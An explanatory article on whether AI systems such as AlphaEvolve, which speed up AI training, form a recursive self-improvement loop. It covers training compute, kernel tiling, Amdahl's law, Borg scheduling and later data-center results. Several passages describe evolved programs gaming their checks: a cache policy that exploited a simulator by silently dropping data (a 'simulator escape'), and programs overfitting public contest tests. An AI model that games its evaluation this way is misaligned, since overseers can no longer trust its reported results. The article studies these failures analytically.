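# AI systems that speed up AI training, and whether they form a recursive loop

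## How a large AI model is trained and where computing time goes

AI systems have begun to improve several parts of AI training: job scheduling in data centers, the low-level code that runs on chips, chip design, and sometimes whole training programs. The best-known case is AlphaEvolve, a coding system built on Google's Gemini language models. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* that the system had shortened Gemini's own training by 1%.

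That could be the start of a loop, in which a better Gemini improves AlphaEvolve, which then improves Gemini further. It could also be good engineering of the kind Google's performance engineers already do, done with a new tool. To tell which it is, we need to know roughly what a training run consists of, because the importance of a 1% saving depends on where in the run it arises and what people do with the time it frees.

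### From the model down to the chip

Most large language models are Transformers, a type of neural network whose arithmetic is nearly all matrix multiplication. Text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer of the network multiplies the numbers that represent those tokens by matrices of parameters, the values that are adjusted during training. In one training step, the model predicts each next token in a batch of text (the forward pass). The training program then works backward through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and an optimizer changes every parameter slightly. A training run repeats this step a very large number of times.

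The forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes four, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one to find the correction to the parameters and one to pass the error to the layer before. This gives the standard estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens for the total number of operations. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the estimate. It is a chapter of *How to Scale Your Model*, a 2025 online textbook by Jacob Austin, Sholto Douglas and other engineers then at Google DeepMind.

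Researchers write the model as a fairly short program, which a compiler translates into operations that a chip can run. Google's compiler, XLA, also fuses neighboring operations so that intermediate results do not have to go to memory and back. Each operation then runs as a kernel, a small program that does one job, such as a matrix multiplication. Compilers generate many kernels automatically. When these are not good enough, engineers write their own, and Google has a separate language, Pallas, for this.

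The kernels run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes five generations of TPUs. Each TPU is built around matrix units, which are grids of multipliers and adders. Ironwood, the 2025 generation, has four grids of 256 by 256. A small, fast memory of 128 mebibytes sits next to the grids, and a main memory more than a thousand times larger sits farther away.

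No single chip can train a large model. An Ironwood pod links 9,216 chips, and a cluster scheduler assigns jobs to groups of machines. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that randomly assigning machines on a 512-GPU cluster can congest the network and slow a job two- or threefold. On early TPUs, a job that needed 128 chips had to wait until 128 adjacent chips were idle. Since the fourth generation, optical switches have let the scheduler join two blocks of 64 from anywhere in the machine. During the training run that *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing, and the rest went to reconfiguring the system around hardware failures or recovering when that did not work.

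All this runs on chips, and a new chip design takes two to three years to reach a data center. *How to Scale Your Model* describes chip designers as betting on what algorithms will look like by then. The delay matters for a recursive loop because a faster kernel can be used in the next training run, or even the current one, while a better circuit helps only years later.

### Why moving data can cost more than arithmetic

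An operation takes at least as long as its arithmetic or its data transfer, whichever is longer. A good kernel comes close to this minimum by fetching the next block of numbers while the matrix unit works on the current one. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* works this out for the TPU v5e, which can perform 197 trillion arithmetic operations per second but can read only about 820 billion bytes per second from main memory. To use this chip's full arithmetic capacity, a kernel has to do about 240 arithmetic operations for every byte it fetches.

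Multiplying two vectors involves only half an operation per byte of data, far too little to keep a chip busy. With square matrices, doubling the length of each side increases the arithmetic eightfold but the data only fourfold, so large matrix multiplications can keep a chip fully occupied. This is a large part of why AI developers settled on architectures dominated by matrix multiplication.

The fast memory has about 22 times the bandwidth of main memory, by the estimate in How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*, but large matrices do not fit in it. The kernel has to cut them into blocks, called tiles, and load some of them several times. With square tiles of side *b* and 16-bit numbers, the multiplication performs roughly *b*/2 operations per byte. Tiles of 128 by 128 give 64, well under the threshold of 240, and tiles of 512 by 512 give 256, just over it. Larger tiles take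 up more of the scarce fast memory, and real matrices do not always divide neatly into them. The best tiling therefore depends on the chip and the shape of the matrix, and no simple formula gives it. It is worth searching for because the same shapes recur often. In a training profile of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, *LM-SimBench* (2026) found that a small set of matrix shapes accounted for most of the time spent on matrix operations.

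The other operation that gets most of the engineers' effort is attention, the step in which a Transformer relates the tokens of a text to one another. For a text of *T* tokens, the model computes a *T* × *T* table of scores, which the softmax function turns into weights using exponentials. The arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length, but in a typical design it is only *T*/(8*D*) of the arithmetic in the ordinary matrix multiplications, where *D* is the width of the model. With a width of about 8,000, attention takes as much arithmetic as those multiplications only at about 64,000 tokens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) documents a pretraining run in which attention made up about 2% of the model's arithmetic.

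Attention's share of running time can be larger than that, because moving the table of scores is slow. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) measured attention at 39% of chip time in a model with 417 million parameters and 8% in Gopher, DeepMind's largest model at the time. More than 70% of that attention time went to encoding the positions of tokens, which is mostly data movement. FlashAttention, a kernel from 2022, moves less data because it computes the table in chunks and keeps only running totals in fast memory, without ever writing out the full table, but the amount of arithmetic is still quadratic.

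The optimizer step is limited by how fast the chip can move data, so faster arithmetic would not shorten it. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) profiled the training of a model with about 14.7 billion parameters. Matrix multiplication and attention kernels took 64.4% of the time. The optimizer step performs only a few operations per parameter, but it took 18.2% because it has to move about 88 gigabytes. At a realistic 1.5 terabytes per second, that should take 59 milliseconds, and Agarwal and colleagues measured 56.

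This balance shifts with every generation of chips. According to figures from Jouppi and colleagues, peak 16-bit arithmetic per TPU rose about 50-fold between 2017 and 2025, while main-memory bandwidth rose about tenfold. This raised the required number of operations per byte from roughly 66 to roughly 316. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) reports a similar shift in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, where the matrix units sped up much more than the units that compute exponentials, so softmax came to take up a substantial part of attention time. Nvidia then doubled the speed of the exponential units in the next version. A kernel tuned for one chip may therefore be poorly suited to its successor and have to be tuned again.

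### Utilization and Amdahl's law

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a workload achieves. For a training run, it equals the tokens processed per second times the operations each token needs, divided by the peak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests aiming for more than 40%. Reported figures vary widely. The Beam run reached 21% in steady operation, and 18% once its engineers counted the slow periods after restarts. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of small Romanian language models, reports 48–52% for the mid-sized models on four GPUs, and much less for the smallest and largest.

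Part of the loss comes from spreading a model over many chips. The chips have to exchange results, and those that handle later layers stand idle until earlier layers finish. The run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations above would occupy a full Ironwood pod for a little over three days at peak speed, about eight days at 40% utilization and sixteen at 20%. Low utilization means there is time to save, but it doesn't show how much of that time anyone can recover, since some of the data exchange is unavoidable. Utilization is also a different measure from the 93.4% for Gemini 2.5, because a chip can be busy nearly all the time and still run at well under half its peak speed.

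How much a faster kernel helps the whole run depends on how much of the run it occupied. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. Suppose an operation takes a share *s* of the total running time, and a new kernel makes it σ times as fast. It now takes *s*/σ, so the saving is

time saved = *s*(1 − 1/σ)

If an operation takes 10% of the running time and a new kernel doubles its speed, the run becomes 5% shorter. Even an infinitely fast kernel would save only 10%. Savings from separate operations add up, and Agarwal and colleagues use this calculation that way.

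The share *s* must include only time that the run spends waiting on the operation. If a multiplication overlaps completely with a slower transfer between chips, speeding up the multiplication doesn't shorten the run, because the transfer still takes just as long. Even a large speedup measured on one kernel in isolation may therefore do little for the whole training run or service, so researchers also need to measure the end-to-end speedup.

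### Cheaper training, better models and faster research

Reports of AI improving AI tend to treat different kinds of results as the same. Gemini's 1% saving means that the same model, with the same abilities, can be trained in slightly less computing time.

A change to the training method can instead yield a better model for the same amount of computing. Researchers usually measure this as algorithmic efficiency, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts the long-run improvement at about threefold per year, with some estimates nearer sixfold, and attributes it mostly to many small changes that accumulate. At the threefold pace, a single 1% saving is roughly equivalent to a little over three days of the field's progress.

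A laboratory that speeds up a training run can use the time saved to train for longer and get a better model. However, performance tends to follow a power law in computing, so 1% more computing yields an improvement that would be hard to detect.

AI can also speed up research, so that the people who develop AI run more experiments or finish each piece of work sooner. Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Faster research doesn't by itself make a training run cheaper. It may matter more over time, because faster researchers can go on to find many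 savings, but it is much harder to measure than the length of a training run.

### Research feedback and recursive self-improvement

Research feedback occurs when an AI system's output makes later AI systems faster or cheaper to develop. All three kinds of result can contribute to it. Its strength depends on more than the size of the original gain. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), only a fraction of a potential gain remains after a successor is built and tested, and that fraction feeds back after a delay.

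Recursive self-improvement is a stronger idea, in which AI systems improve AI systems and become better at making further improvements as a result. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a feedback process in 1965. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the modern definition to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who required that the system get better at improving itself, not only at some task. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that the gains must continue through a sequence of systems, each of which helps produce the next.

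Authors disagree mainly about whether recursive self-improvement can include people in the process. Genewein and colleagues use the term broadly. They say weak loops with human involvement are "arguably already at play", and they discuss AlphaEvolve as a concrete form of algorithmic self-improvement. OpenAI, as quoted in DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), sees "early signs" in today's systems. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026, "We are not there yet." Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) likewise describes an AI system that designs and creates a better one, which then does the same. Because OpenAI and Anthropic use the term differently, they could give these different answers even if they agreed on every fact.

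*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes whether AI improvement is autonomous from whether it is sustained. It allows for recursive improvement spread across people, AI agents and automatic tests, and reserves "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for cases with little human direction. It also cautions that a growing role for AI in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process. By these definitions, Gemini's shorter training is a small amount of research feedback, as long as Google uses the freed computing time to develop AI. It would be recursive self-improvement only if the resulting Gemini models made AlphaEvolve better at finding the next saving, and the one after that.

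## How AlphaEvolve searches for better code, shown on data-center scheduling

Gemini's role in AlphaEvolve is to propose changes to programs, so a better Gemini can improve AlphaEvolve only through these proposals. Ordinary software runs each changed program, scores it, stores it and picks the programs to show Gemini next. People write the starting program and the test that scores each program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which reports on AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, describes two main components, a language model that varies programs and an evaluator, usually written by the user, that measures them.

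### One turn of the loop

The user begins with a complete program and puts special comments around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The rest of the code stays fixed and runs the marked parts. The starting code can be crude, even a one-line function that always returns the same number. For the commercial version, on general sale since July 2026, Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* says the starting code should already give correct results but need to perform better.

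The user also writes the evaluator, an automatic test that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. Some evaluators are very simple. If the task is to find the largest graph with a certain property, the evaluator checks that the program's graph has the property and returns its size. Others are large jobs, such as training a neural network and measuring its accuracy. Google DeepMind considers it feasible to use around 100 hours of computing on one candidate, because a search needs only thousands of candidates.

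In each turn of the loop, AlphaEvolve draws from a database of the programs tried so far, taking one program to change, called the parent, and several others as inspiration. It then builds a prompt from their code, their scores and instructions for proposing a change. In an illustrative example from the white paper, the program trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier version that reached 79.6% accuracy, the current version, which reached 86.2%, and a request for a new idea. Gemini's reply increases the network's main blocks from three to six and switches to a different optimizer.

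Users can add equations, code or whole research papers to the prompt. AlphaEvolve also varies the prompts so that Gemini doesn't keep getting the same one. AlphaEvolve picks at random from alternative wordings that the user supplies, and Gemini can write further instructions itself. The system keeps these instructions, known as meta prompts, in a second database and evolves them the same way as the programs.

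The 2025 system used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster one, produced most of the suggestions, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. A model normally replies with an edit that specifies a passage in the parent program and its replacement. If the program is very short, the model can rewrite all of it.

AlphaEvolve then applies the edit and scores the result, usually in stages. It first runs the new program through a small, quick test, which catches most faulty code. Only programs that score well enough go on to harder tests. This saves a lot of computing when the full test is long. If the full test took 100 hours of computing, running it on 2,000 candidates would take 200,000 hours. A separate call to a language model can grade qualities that are hard to test with code, such as how simple a program is.

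The scored program goes into the database, which also determines what later prompts contain. AlphaEvolve could get stuck on one idea if it always built on the single best program, so its database borrows from two older methods. MAP-Elites sorts programs by traits such as length or complexity and keeps the best of each kind, while island models keep several populations that develop mostly apart. A mediocre program with an unusual design can then stay in the database long enough for AlphaEvolve to build on it. Google DeepMind also found that tracking several scores often improved results even when only one score mattered, perhaps because programs that do well on different measures give Gemini more varied examples.

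Many of these turns run at the same time. Gemini's parameters don't change during the search, so anything gained from it is stored in the database. Progress can take a long chain of edits. One of AlphaEvolve's programs for finding matrix-multiplication algorithms was 15 changes away from its starting version.

### The work that people still do

Google DeepMind says people define the "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out the "How?". Defining the "What?" can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people use AlphaEvolve in mathematics, found that experts worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only after seeing what the search returned.

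Users of the commercial version have the same job. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists two essential inputs, a starting program and an evaluator. The customer runs the evaluator on its own machines and sends back the scores. A director at the software company JetBrains says in the same announcement that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". Searches vary widely in size. The retailer Coolblue needed about 200 iterations to improve a demand forecast, while the payments company Klarna went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks.

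Reports that AlphaEvolve found something "in days" usually cover only the automated search. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, asked Google DeepMind to publish the human time, number of attempts and amount of computing behind its results, including the failures. Without these figures, it is hard to tell how well the system works before experts adjust it to a problem.

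AlphaEvolve works only on problems with an automatic evaluator, which Google DeepMind calls its main limitation. It suits computer systems, where a program can measure speed or memory use, but can't be used on problems that need experiments by hand. The evaluator must also measure what people want, because the search will favor code that scores well even if it doesn't do what they want.

In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe running into such a gap. They used AlphaEvolve to design cache replacement policies, the rules for what a processor drops from a small, fast memory when it is full. The evaluator was ChampSim, a widely used processor simulator. One early policy seemed to beat the best published policy by 3–4%. It sent some writes around the cache, which ChampSim doesn't support, so the data disappeared. The simulated processor ran faster because it no longer had to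 store that data.

ChampSim has a check against this, but the compiler removes it when building the fast version of the simulator, which the search needed. The simulator also replays a recorded program without computing its results, so the missing data never led to a wrong answer that a test could catch. Gupta and colleagues call this a "simulator escape".

The same project needed people for more routine checks. The researchers prompted Gemini to keep each policy's storage under 48 kilobytes and its design realistic for hardware, but the models sometimes didn't follow such instructions. An automatic rule could reject programs that were too long. It was harder to measure how much physical storage a simulated policy would need, so the researchers checked that by hand. They also analyzed the winning policy to find out why it worked, and they expect this kind of verification to remain a bottleneck.

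### Which parts of the system matter, and what came before it

Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve's design with ablations, experiments that remove one component and compare the results. The experiments used two tasks. One was finding ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications. The other was the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve worked on this problem in more than three dimensions.

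On the matrix task, the researchers tried five reduced versions:

- a version without evolution, in which Gemini received the same starting program every time
- a version without problem-specific context in the prompt
- a version without meta prompts
- a version that could change only one function instead of the whole file
- a version with a single small language model in place of the mixture

On the kissing number problem, they tried only the first two. Every reduced version did clearly worse than the full system, averaged over three runs. The small-model result is most relevant to a recursive loop because it means that AlphaEvolve gets better results from better models, but it is one comparison on one mathematical task. The ablations did not cover scheduling or any other engineering problem, and they don't measure how much a typical improvement between Gemini generations would help.

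AlphaEvolve follows several narrower systems. In 2022, AlphaTensor found new matrix-multiplication algorithms using reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. According to Davis, DeepMind later conceded that it could not extend AlphaTensor to other problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaDev found better sorting algorithms. AlphaEvolve builds directly on FunSearch, which paired a language model with evolutionary search in 2023. FunSearch could evolve a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from its language model, and did not benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines in any language and needs only thousands of samples. Davis found the drop from millions to thousands remarkable and unexpected, but considered most of the other differences normal progress between versions of a program.

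AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result continues AlphaTensor's work. It multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm uses. The savings in Gemini's training came from a separate result, a better choice of tiles for an existing kernel. Davis doubts that the new algorithm has much practical value, because it uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real numbers, and each complex multiplication takes three real multiplications.

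### What the search actually changes

A rising score doesn't show whether a search has found a new idea or only better settings for an old one. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* by recording every program from 121 runs. They used four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, five language models and 16 tasks, with 100 iterations per run. The tasks were mathematics problems, such as packing circles, and programming contest problems with no known perfect answer.

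The most common edits changed numbers, such as thresholds and step sizes. Edits that changed the algorithm's structure or made it more efficient were rarer but more likely to raise the score. Adding an external software library seemed to help most, though this was the one category that the automatic labeling did not identify reliably.

The best program at the end of a run was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program, so most of the 100 iterations explored branches that did not lead to it. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

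Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much of the gain came from tuning numbers. They took programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical tasks, kept their structure fixed, and let a standard optimization method adjust the numbers, using only 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of the 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. This suggests that the later part of a search may often do work that a much simpler tool could do with less computation.

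For each of 36 improvements, the researchers gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program, but the new programs typically recovered about three-quarters of the original score. This suggests that an improvement usually depends more on the material collected in the prompt than on one lucky answer.

Programs can also fit the evaluator too closely. The search used the contest problems' public tests, but private tests determine the contest results. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on. On one problem, a system gained about 1,600 rating points on the private tests, while another lost about the same amount even though its score on the public tests had gone up.

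None of the four systems was AlphaEvolve, which can run for thousands of samples and usually works on harder engineering problems. The findings still suggest checking whether an AlphaEvolve improvement is more than tuned numbers and whether it holds on data the search never used. The scheduling result does well on both.

### Fitting jobs onto Google's machines

Borg is the software that assigns computing jobs to machines across Google's data centers. Each job needs processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, it can't take another job, so the idle processors are stranded. Better placement recovers some of this capacity without new hardware.

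Google DeepMind treated this as bin packing with two dimensions. The machines are bins with a limited amount of CPU and memory, and the jobs are items that use some of each. Bin packing is hard even when all the items are known in advance, and Borg has to place jobs as they arrive. It therefore uses a heuristic, a quick rule that usually gives good results without guaranteeing the best. The heuristic scores machines for a waiting job, and Borg puts the job on the machine with the highest score, though other objectives also affect the choice.

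That heuristic was the only part AlphaEvolve had to change. The starting version was the one already in use at Google. The evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centers, which worked from historical snapshots of the jobs and machines. An early version of AlphaEvolve arrived at a very short function. Let *x* be the job's CPU requirement divided by the machine's free CPU, and *y* the job's memory requirement divided by the machine's free memory. The function is

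score = −(*x* + *y* + *y*/*x* + *x*/*y*)

Suppose a job needs 4 CPUs and 16 GB of memory, and three machines have room for it.

| Free on the machine | *x* | *y* | Score | Free after the job is placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 4 CPUs, 16 GB |
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 | nothing |
| 5 CPUs, 64 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | about −4.56 | 1 CPU, 48 GB |

The third machine ranks last because the job would leave it with 48 GB of memory but only one CPU, so most of that memory would probably be stranded. The terms *y*/*x* and *x*/*y* produce this low score. Their sum is smallest, at 2, when the job takes equal shares of the free CPU and free memory, and it grows as the shares become more unequal. If one share is more than about 3.7 times the other, the machine scores below −4 and ranks behind even a machine that the job would fill completely.

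The terms *x* and *y* favor machines with plenty of room, so the first machine beats the second, although the second is a perfect fit. Best fit, a common rule for bin packing, would choose the second machine because it leaves the least space over. The new function is tailored to Google's jobs and machines, and a company with another mix might do better with a different function.

The formula's four terms all have the same weight, so it contains no finely tuned numbers. Its advantage over the previous heuristic must therefore come from its form, not from the number-tuning that Pelleriti and colleagues often found. It is also short enough for an engineer to check by hand. Google DeepMind preferred it to a heuristic from deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to understand, debug and deploy.

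Even a bad heuristic could not have put a job on a machine unable to run it, because Borg first finds the machines that are available and have enough room, and only then uses the heuristic to rank them. A poor ranking could still waste capacity by stranding more CPU or memory. Scheduling suits AlphaEvolve because the evaluator only has to measure how good a placement is, while Borg guarantees that the placement is valid, a guarantee the cache simulator did not provide.

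The researchers tested the function on recent workloads unseen during the search. It beat the heuristic Google was using, so Google introduced it across its entire fleet. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator's results. On average, the function recovers 0.7% of Google's fleet-wide computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it had been in production for more than a year by May 2025.

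The scheduling result was tested on unseen data and then measured in real use. Together these are strong evidence, and few other AlphaEvolve results have both, but only Google can make these measurements. Davis found the result impressive but thought too little detail had been published to judge it in depth.

In a fleet of 100,000 machines, recovering 0.7% of capacity would be like adding 700 machines without buying any. The saving lasts as long as the function is in use, but it doesn't grow by itself, and a second search would have less stranded capacity left to recover.

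The 0.7% figure is also a poor measure of the effect on AI training. The function accounts for only CPU and memory, not accelerators, and the 0.7% is an average over Google's whole fleet, which also runs services such as search, email and databases. Some of the recovered capacity may help AI development, such as by preparing training data or running evaluators, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how much. The 0.7% can't be added to the 1% reduction in Gemini's training time because one measures fleet capacity and the other measures training time.

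### Later results in data centers

In May 2026, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a core part of its infrastructure and reported further results, including better cache replacement policies, a more efficient database and smaller programs. It also reported work on the circuits of future TPUs. The published evidence for these results varies a lot.

Google DeepMind says the cache work achieved in two days what had previously taken months. In *ArchAgent*, which describes that work, Gupta and colleagues measured speed in instructions per clock cycle on a simulated four-core processor running recorded Google workloads. The simplest standard policy drops from the cache whatever the processor has gone longest without using. Compared with that policy, the best earlier one was 2.9% faster and AlphaEvolve's was 8.2% faster.

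This margin is probably so large partly because others had done little work on these workloads. On the Google workloads, Mockingjay, the best published policy on a standard set of benchmark programs, was 9.5% slower than the simplest policy. On the standard benchmark, where researchers have competed for years, AlphaEvolve took 18 days to gain 0.9 percentage points over Mockingjay. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this was still three to five times faster than people had developed earlier policies.

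The tests were also weaker than those for Borg. Simulating one multi-core workload in full could take two to four days, so the search used short excerpts. For the Google workloads, the final test ran longer excerpts of the same 11 workloads used in the search. The search and tests all ran in a simulator, and building such a policy into a real chip would take years. *ArchAgent v2* (2026) applies the approach to the prefetcher, the part of the processor that loads data before a program requests it.

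Spanner, the database Google uses for many of its services, stores new data in sorted files and regularly merges them, a process known as compaction. Each merge writes the same data to storage again. AlphaEvolve improved the rules for these merges, and Google DeepMind reports that this reduced write amplification, the amount written to storage relative to the amount requested, by 20%. If Spanner had been writing ten bytes for each byte requested, it would now write eight. The announcement does not describe the new rules or the test, so it is hard to judge the result or its effect on overall costs.

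Google DeepMind also says that AlphaEvolve provided insights for compiler strategies that cut the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov et al., 2026), which uses AlphaEvolve to improve compilers, reports a closely matching result. Its main target was inlining, in which a compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. This can make programs larger or smaller, depending on what the compiler can remove afterward. As with Borg, existing software first checks that inlining is permitted at a given place, and the evolved heuristic only decides whether to do it, so a poor decision makes the program larger or slower but not incorrect.

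The best heuristic reduced the size of more than ten of Google's production programs by 8.79% on average. The neural network that Google already used for this decision achieved 8.52%, though it had not been retrained for about two years, so the gain over it was about a quarter of a percentage point. The bigger advantage may be that the new heuristic is only 143 lines of readable code, while the handwritten one in LLVM, the open-source compiler that Google builds on, is 2,115 lines. But LLVM's heuristic serves more purposes, and Chen and colleagues caution that a version of the new one with the same scope might be longer.

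They also avoided the inefficient tuning that Pelleriti and colleagues describe by having Gemini write the heuristic's logic and leave the numerical thresholds for a separate tuning program to fill in. The share of candidates that didn't work fell from over 65% to 13%, and the search reduced the size of its test program by more than 5% in about five hours.

Making programs faster was harder than making them smaller. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search got stuck at a heuristic that made the test program 2.4% slower than LLVM's own heuristic did. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, starting from scratch, also failed to beat LLVM after about a week. But when Gemini 3 Pro started from the best heuristic Gemini 2.5 Pro had found, it produced one that made the program 0.61% faster than LLVM's did. This is a small example of a better model taking a search further, though it succeeded only by building on the earlier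 model's result. The test program was a compiler, so the 0.61% speedup is not a saving in AI training.

*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a presentation to compiler developers, comes closest to AI training in its work on Google's XLA compiler. One task was to divide a neural network among many TPUs, and *Magellan* reports that AlphaEvolve's solution ranked fourth among 20 teams in a contest on this problem. On another XLA task, choosing between equivalent ways to carry out the same computation, AlphaEvolve's heuristic did 7% better than handwritten ones, as estimated by a cost model. The researchers had not yet tested either result in the complete compiler, so these results do not show that any model trains faster.

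## AI-written improvements to the code that runs training

The 1% cut in Gemini's training time came from a change to one matrix multiplication kernel. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that sets the kernel's tile sizes, without changing the kernel's arithmetic. Google DeepMind put the new rule into production, so it has affected real training, unlike the XLA experiments.

### Choosing tiles for Gemini's kernel

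To multiply two matrices, the kernel needs three tile dimensions: how many rows of the first matrix to take at a time, how many columns of the second, and how much of the dimension they share. The best choice depends partly on the chip. A dimension of 300, for example, takes two passes through a matrix unit that is 256 wide, and the second pass uses only 44 of the 256 columns. The best choice also depends on neighboring operations, which need some of the same fast memory, and on the compiler, which has quirks and may fuse extra operations into the kernel. A rule that ignores some of these factors will choose badly for some matrices.

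Engineers usually pick tile sizes with an autotuner or a heuristic. An autotuner tries many sizes on the chip and keeps the fastest, but it has to run again whenever a researcher changes the shape of a matrix, which interrupts the researcher's work. A heuristic computes the tile sizes directly from the shape, so it works immediately for any matrix. Writing a good heuristic takes detailed knowledge of both the kernel and the hardware. Google already had one designed by experts, and AlphaEvolve had to find a faster one.

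The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, using the tile sizes that each candidate heuristic produced. This avoided the problem that Gupta and colleagues had with their cache simulator, because there was no simulator to exploit. Google collected the matrix shapes automatically from the kernel's users. AlphaEvolve used half of them during the search, and the researchers kept the other half to test whether the heuristic worked on new shapes.

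That split guards against a heuristic that only memorizes good tile sizes for the shapes it has seen. The split is a weaker test of how well the heuristic will work on future models, because both halves came from the same users over the same period.

Correctness was easier to guarantee. Tile sizes change the order in which the kernel multiplies and adds, but not the product, apart from tiny rounding differences. A bad heuristic could therefore slow training but not make the kernel compute the wrong thing. Correctness was also easier to guarantee for the scheduling function.

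### From 23% on the kernel to 1% of the run

The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' heuristic did, and Google DeepMind reports a "corresponding 1% reduction" in Gemini's overall training time. Amdahl's law, run backward, gives the share of training time that the kernel must have taken:

*s* = time saved / (1 − 1/σ)

If "23% faster" means the kernel ran at 1.23 times its old speed, the kernel's share of training time was 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. If it means the kernel took 23% less time, the share was 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%. Both figures are rough, because the 1% could be rounded from a number between 0.5% and 1.5%, which would put the share between about 2% and 8%. The calculation also assumes that the average over the collected shapes matches the average over a real training run, where some shapes come up far more often than others.

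A share of around 5% is small for a matrix multiplication kernel. Matrix multiplication and attention took nearly two-thirds of the time in the run that Agarwal and colleagues profiled. Gemini is a different model on different chips, but other kernels presumably do most of its matrix arithmetic, and AlphaEvolve might be able to speed those up too.

After the improvement, this kernel takes a little over 4% of the training time, which is the most that further speedups to it could save. A second 23% speedup would shorten training by about 0.8%.

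VentureBeat, a technology news site, cites an estimate that training Gemini Ultra, a 2023 model, cost at least $191 million. A 1% saving on a run of that size is worth about $1.9 million, and it recurs in every run that uses the kernel in the same way. Google DeepMind has not published the cost of the search, but a search that needs thousands of short kernel timings should cost far less than $1.9 million.

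The evidence for the 1% reduction in training time is weaker than for the 0.7% from scheduling, which Google DeepMind confirmed in production. The company doesn't say whether it timed whole training runs with and without the new tiles or calculated the 1% from the kernel's share of training time. The figure is plausible either way, because that share is easy to measure.

Google has not published a second figure of this kind. Google Cloud repeated the 23% and 1% figures in December 2025. When Google DeepMind reviewed AlphaEvolve's first year in May 2026, it listed new results for databases, caches and chips, but no further reduction in Gemini's training time. Google may well have made such gains without announcing them. Still, a series of savings, each helping to find the next, would be much stronger evidence of a loop than the single saving on the public record.

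It is less clear how much of engineers' time AlphaEvolve saved. The Google DeepMind announcement says it reduced weeks of work to days, but the white paper from the same month puts the original work at several months. The difference matters for estimating how much faster research became, and neither figure includes people's work on the setup.

Faster kernel tuning can save engineers time with each new TPU generation or large change to a model's dimensions. If each round of tuning takes days, they can also tune kernels that were never worth several months of their time.

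### A faster attention kernel, for inference

AlphaEvolve's other kernel result in 2025 was a larger speedup, but it concerns inference, the running of a model that is already trained. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up the attention step of an important Transformer that it runs at scale on GPUs. That step consists of a FlashAttention kernel and surrounding code that prepares the inputs and processes the outputs.

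AlphaEvolve worked at an unusually low level, directly editing the intermediate versions of a program that the XLA compiler produces as it translates the program into machine instructions. Engineers read these versions when debugging but rarely edit them, and the compiler has already optimized them heavily. AlphaEvolve's edits made the kernel 32% faster and the surrounding code 15% faster, so the gain for the whole attention step lies between the two. The announcement gives the kernel figure as "up to 32.5%".

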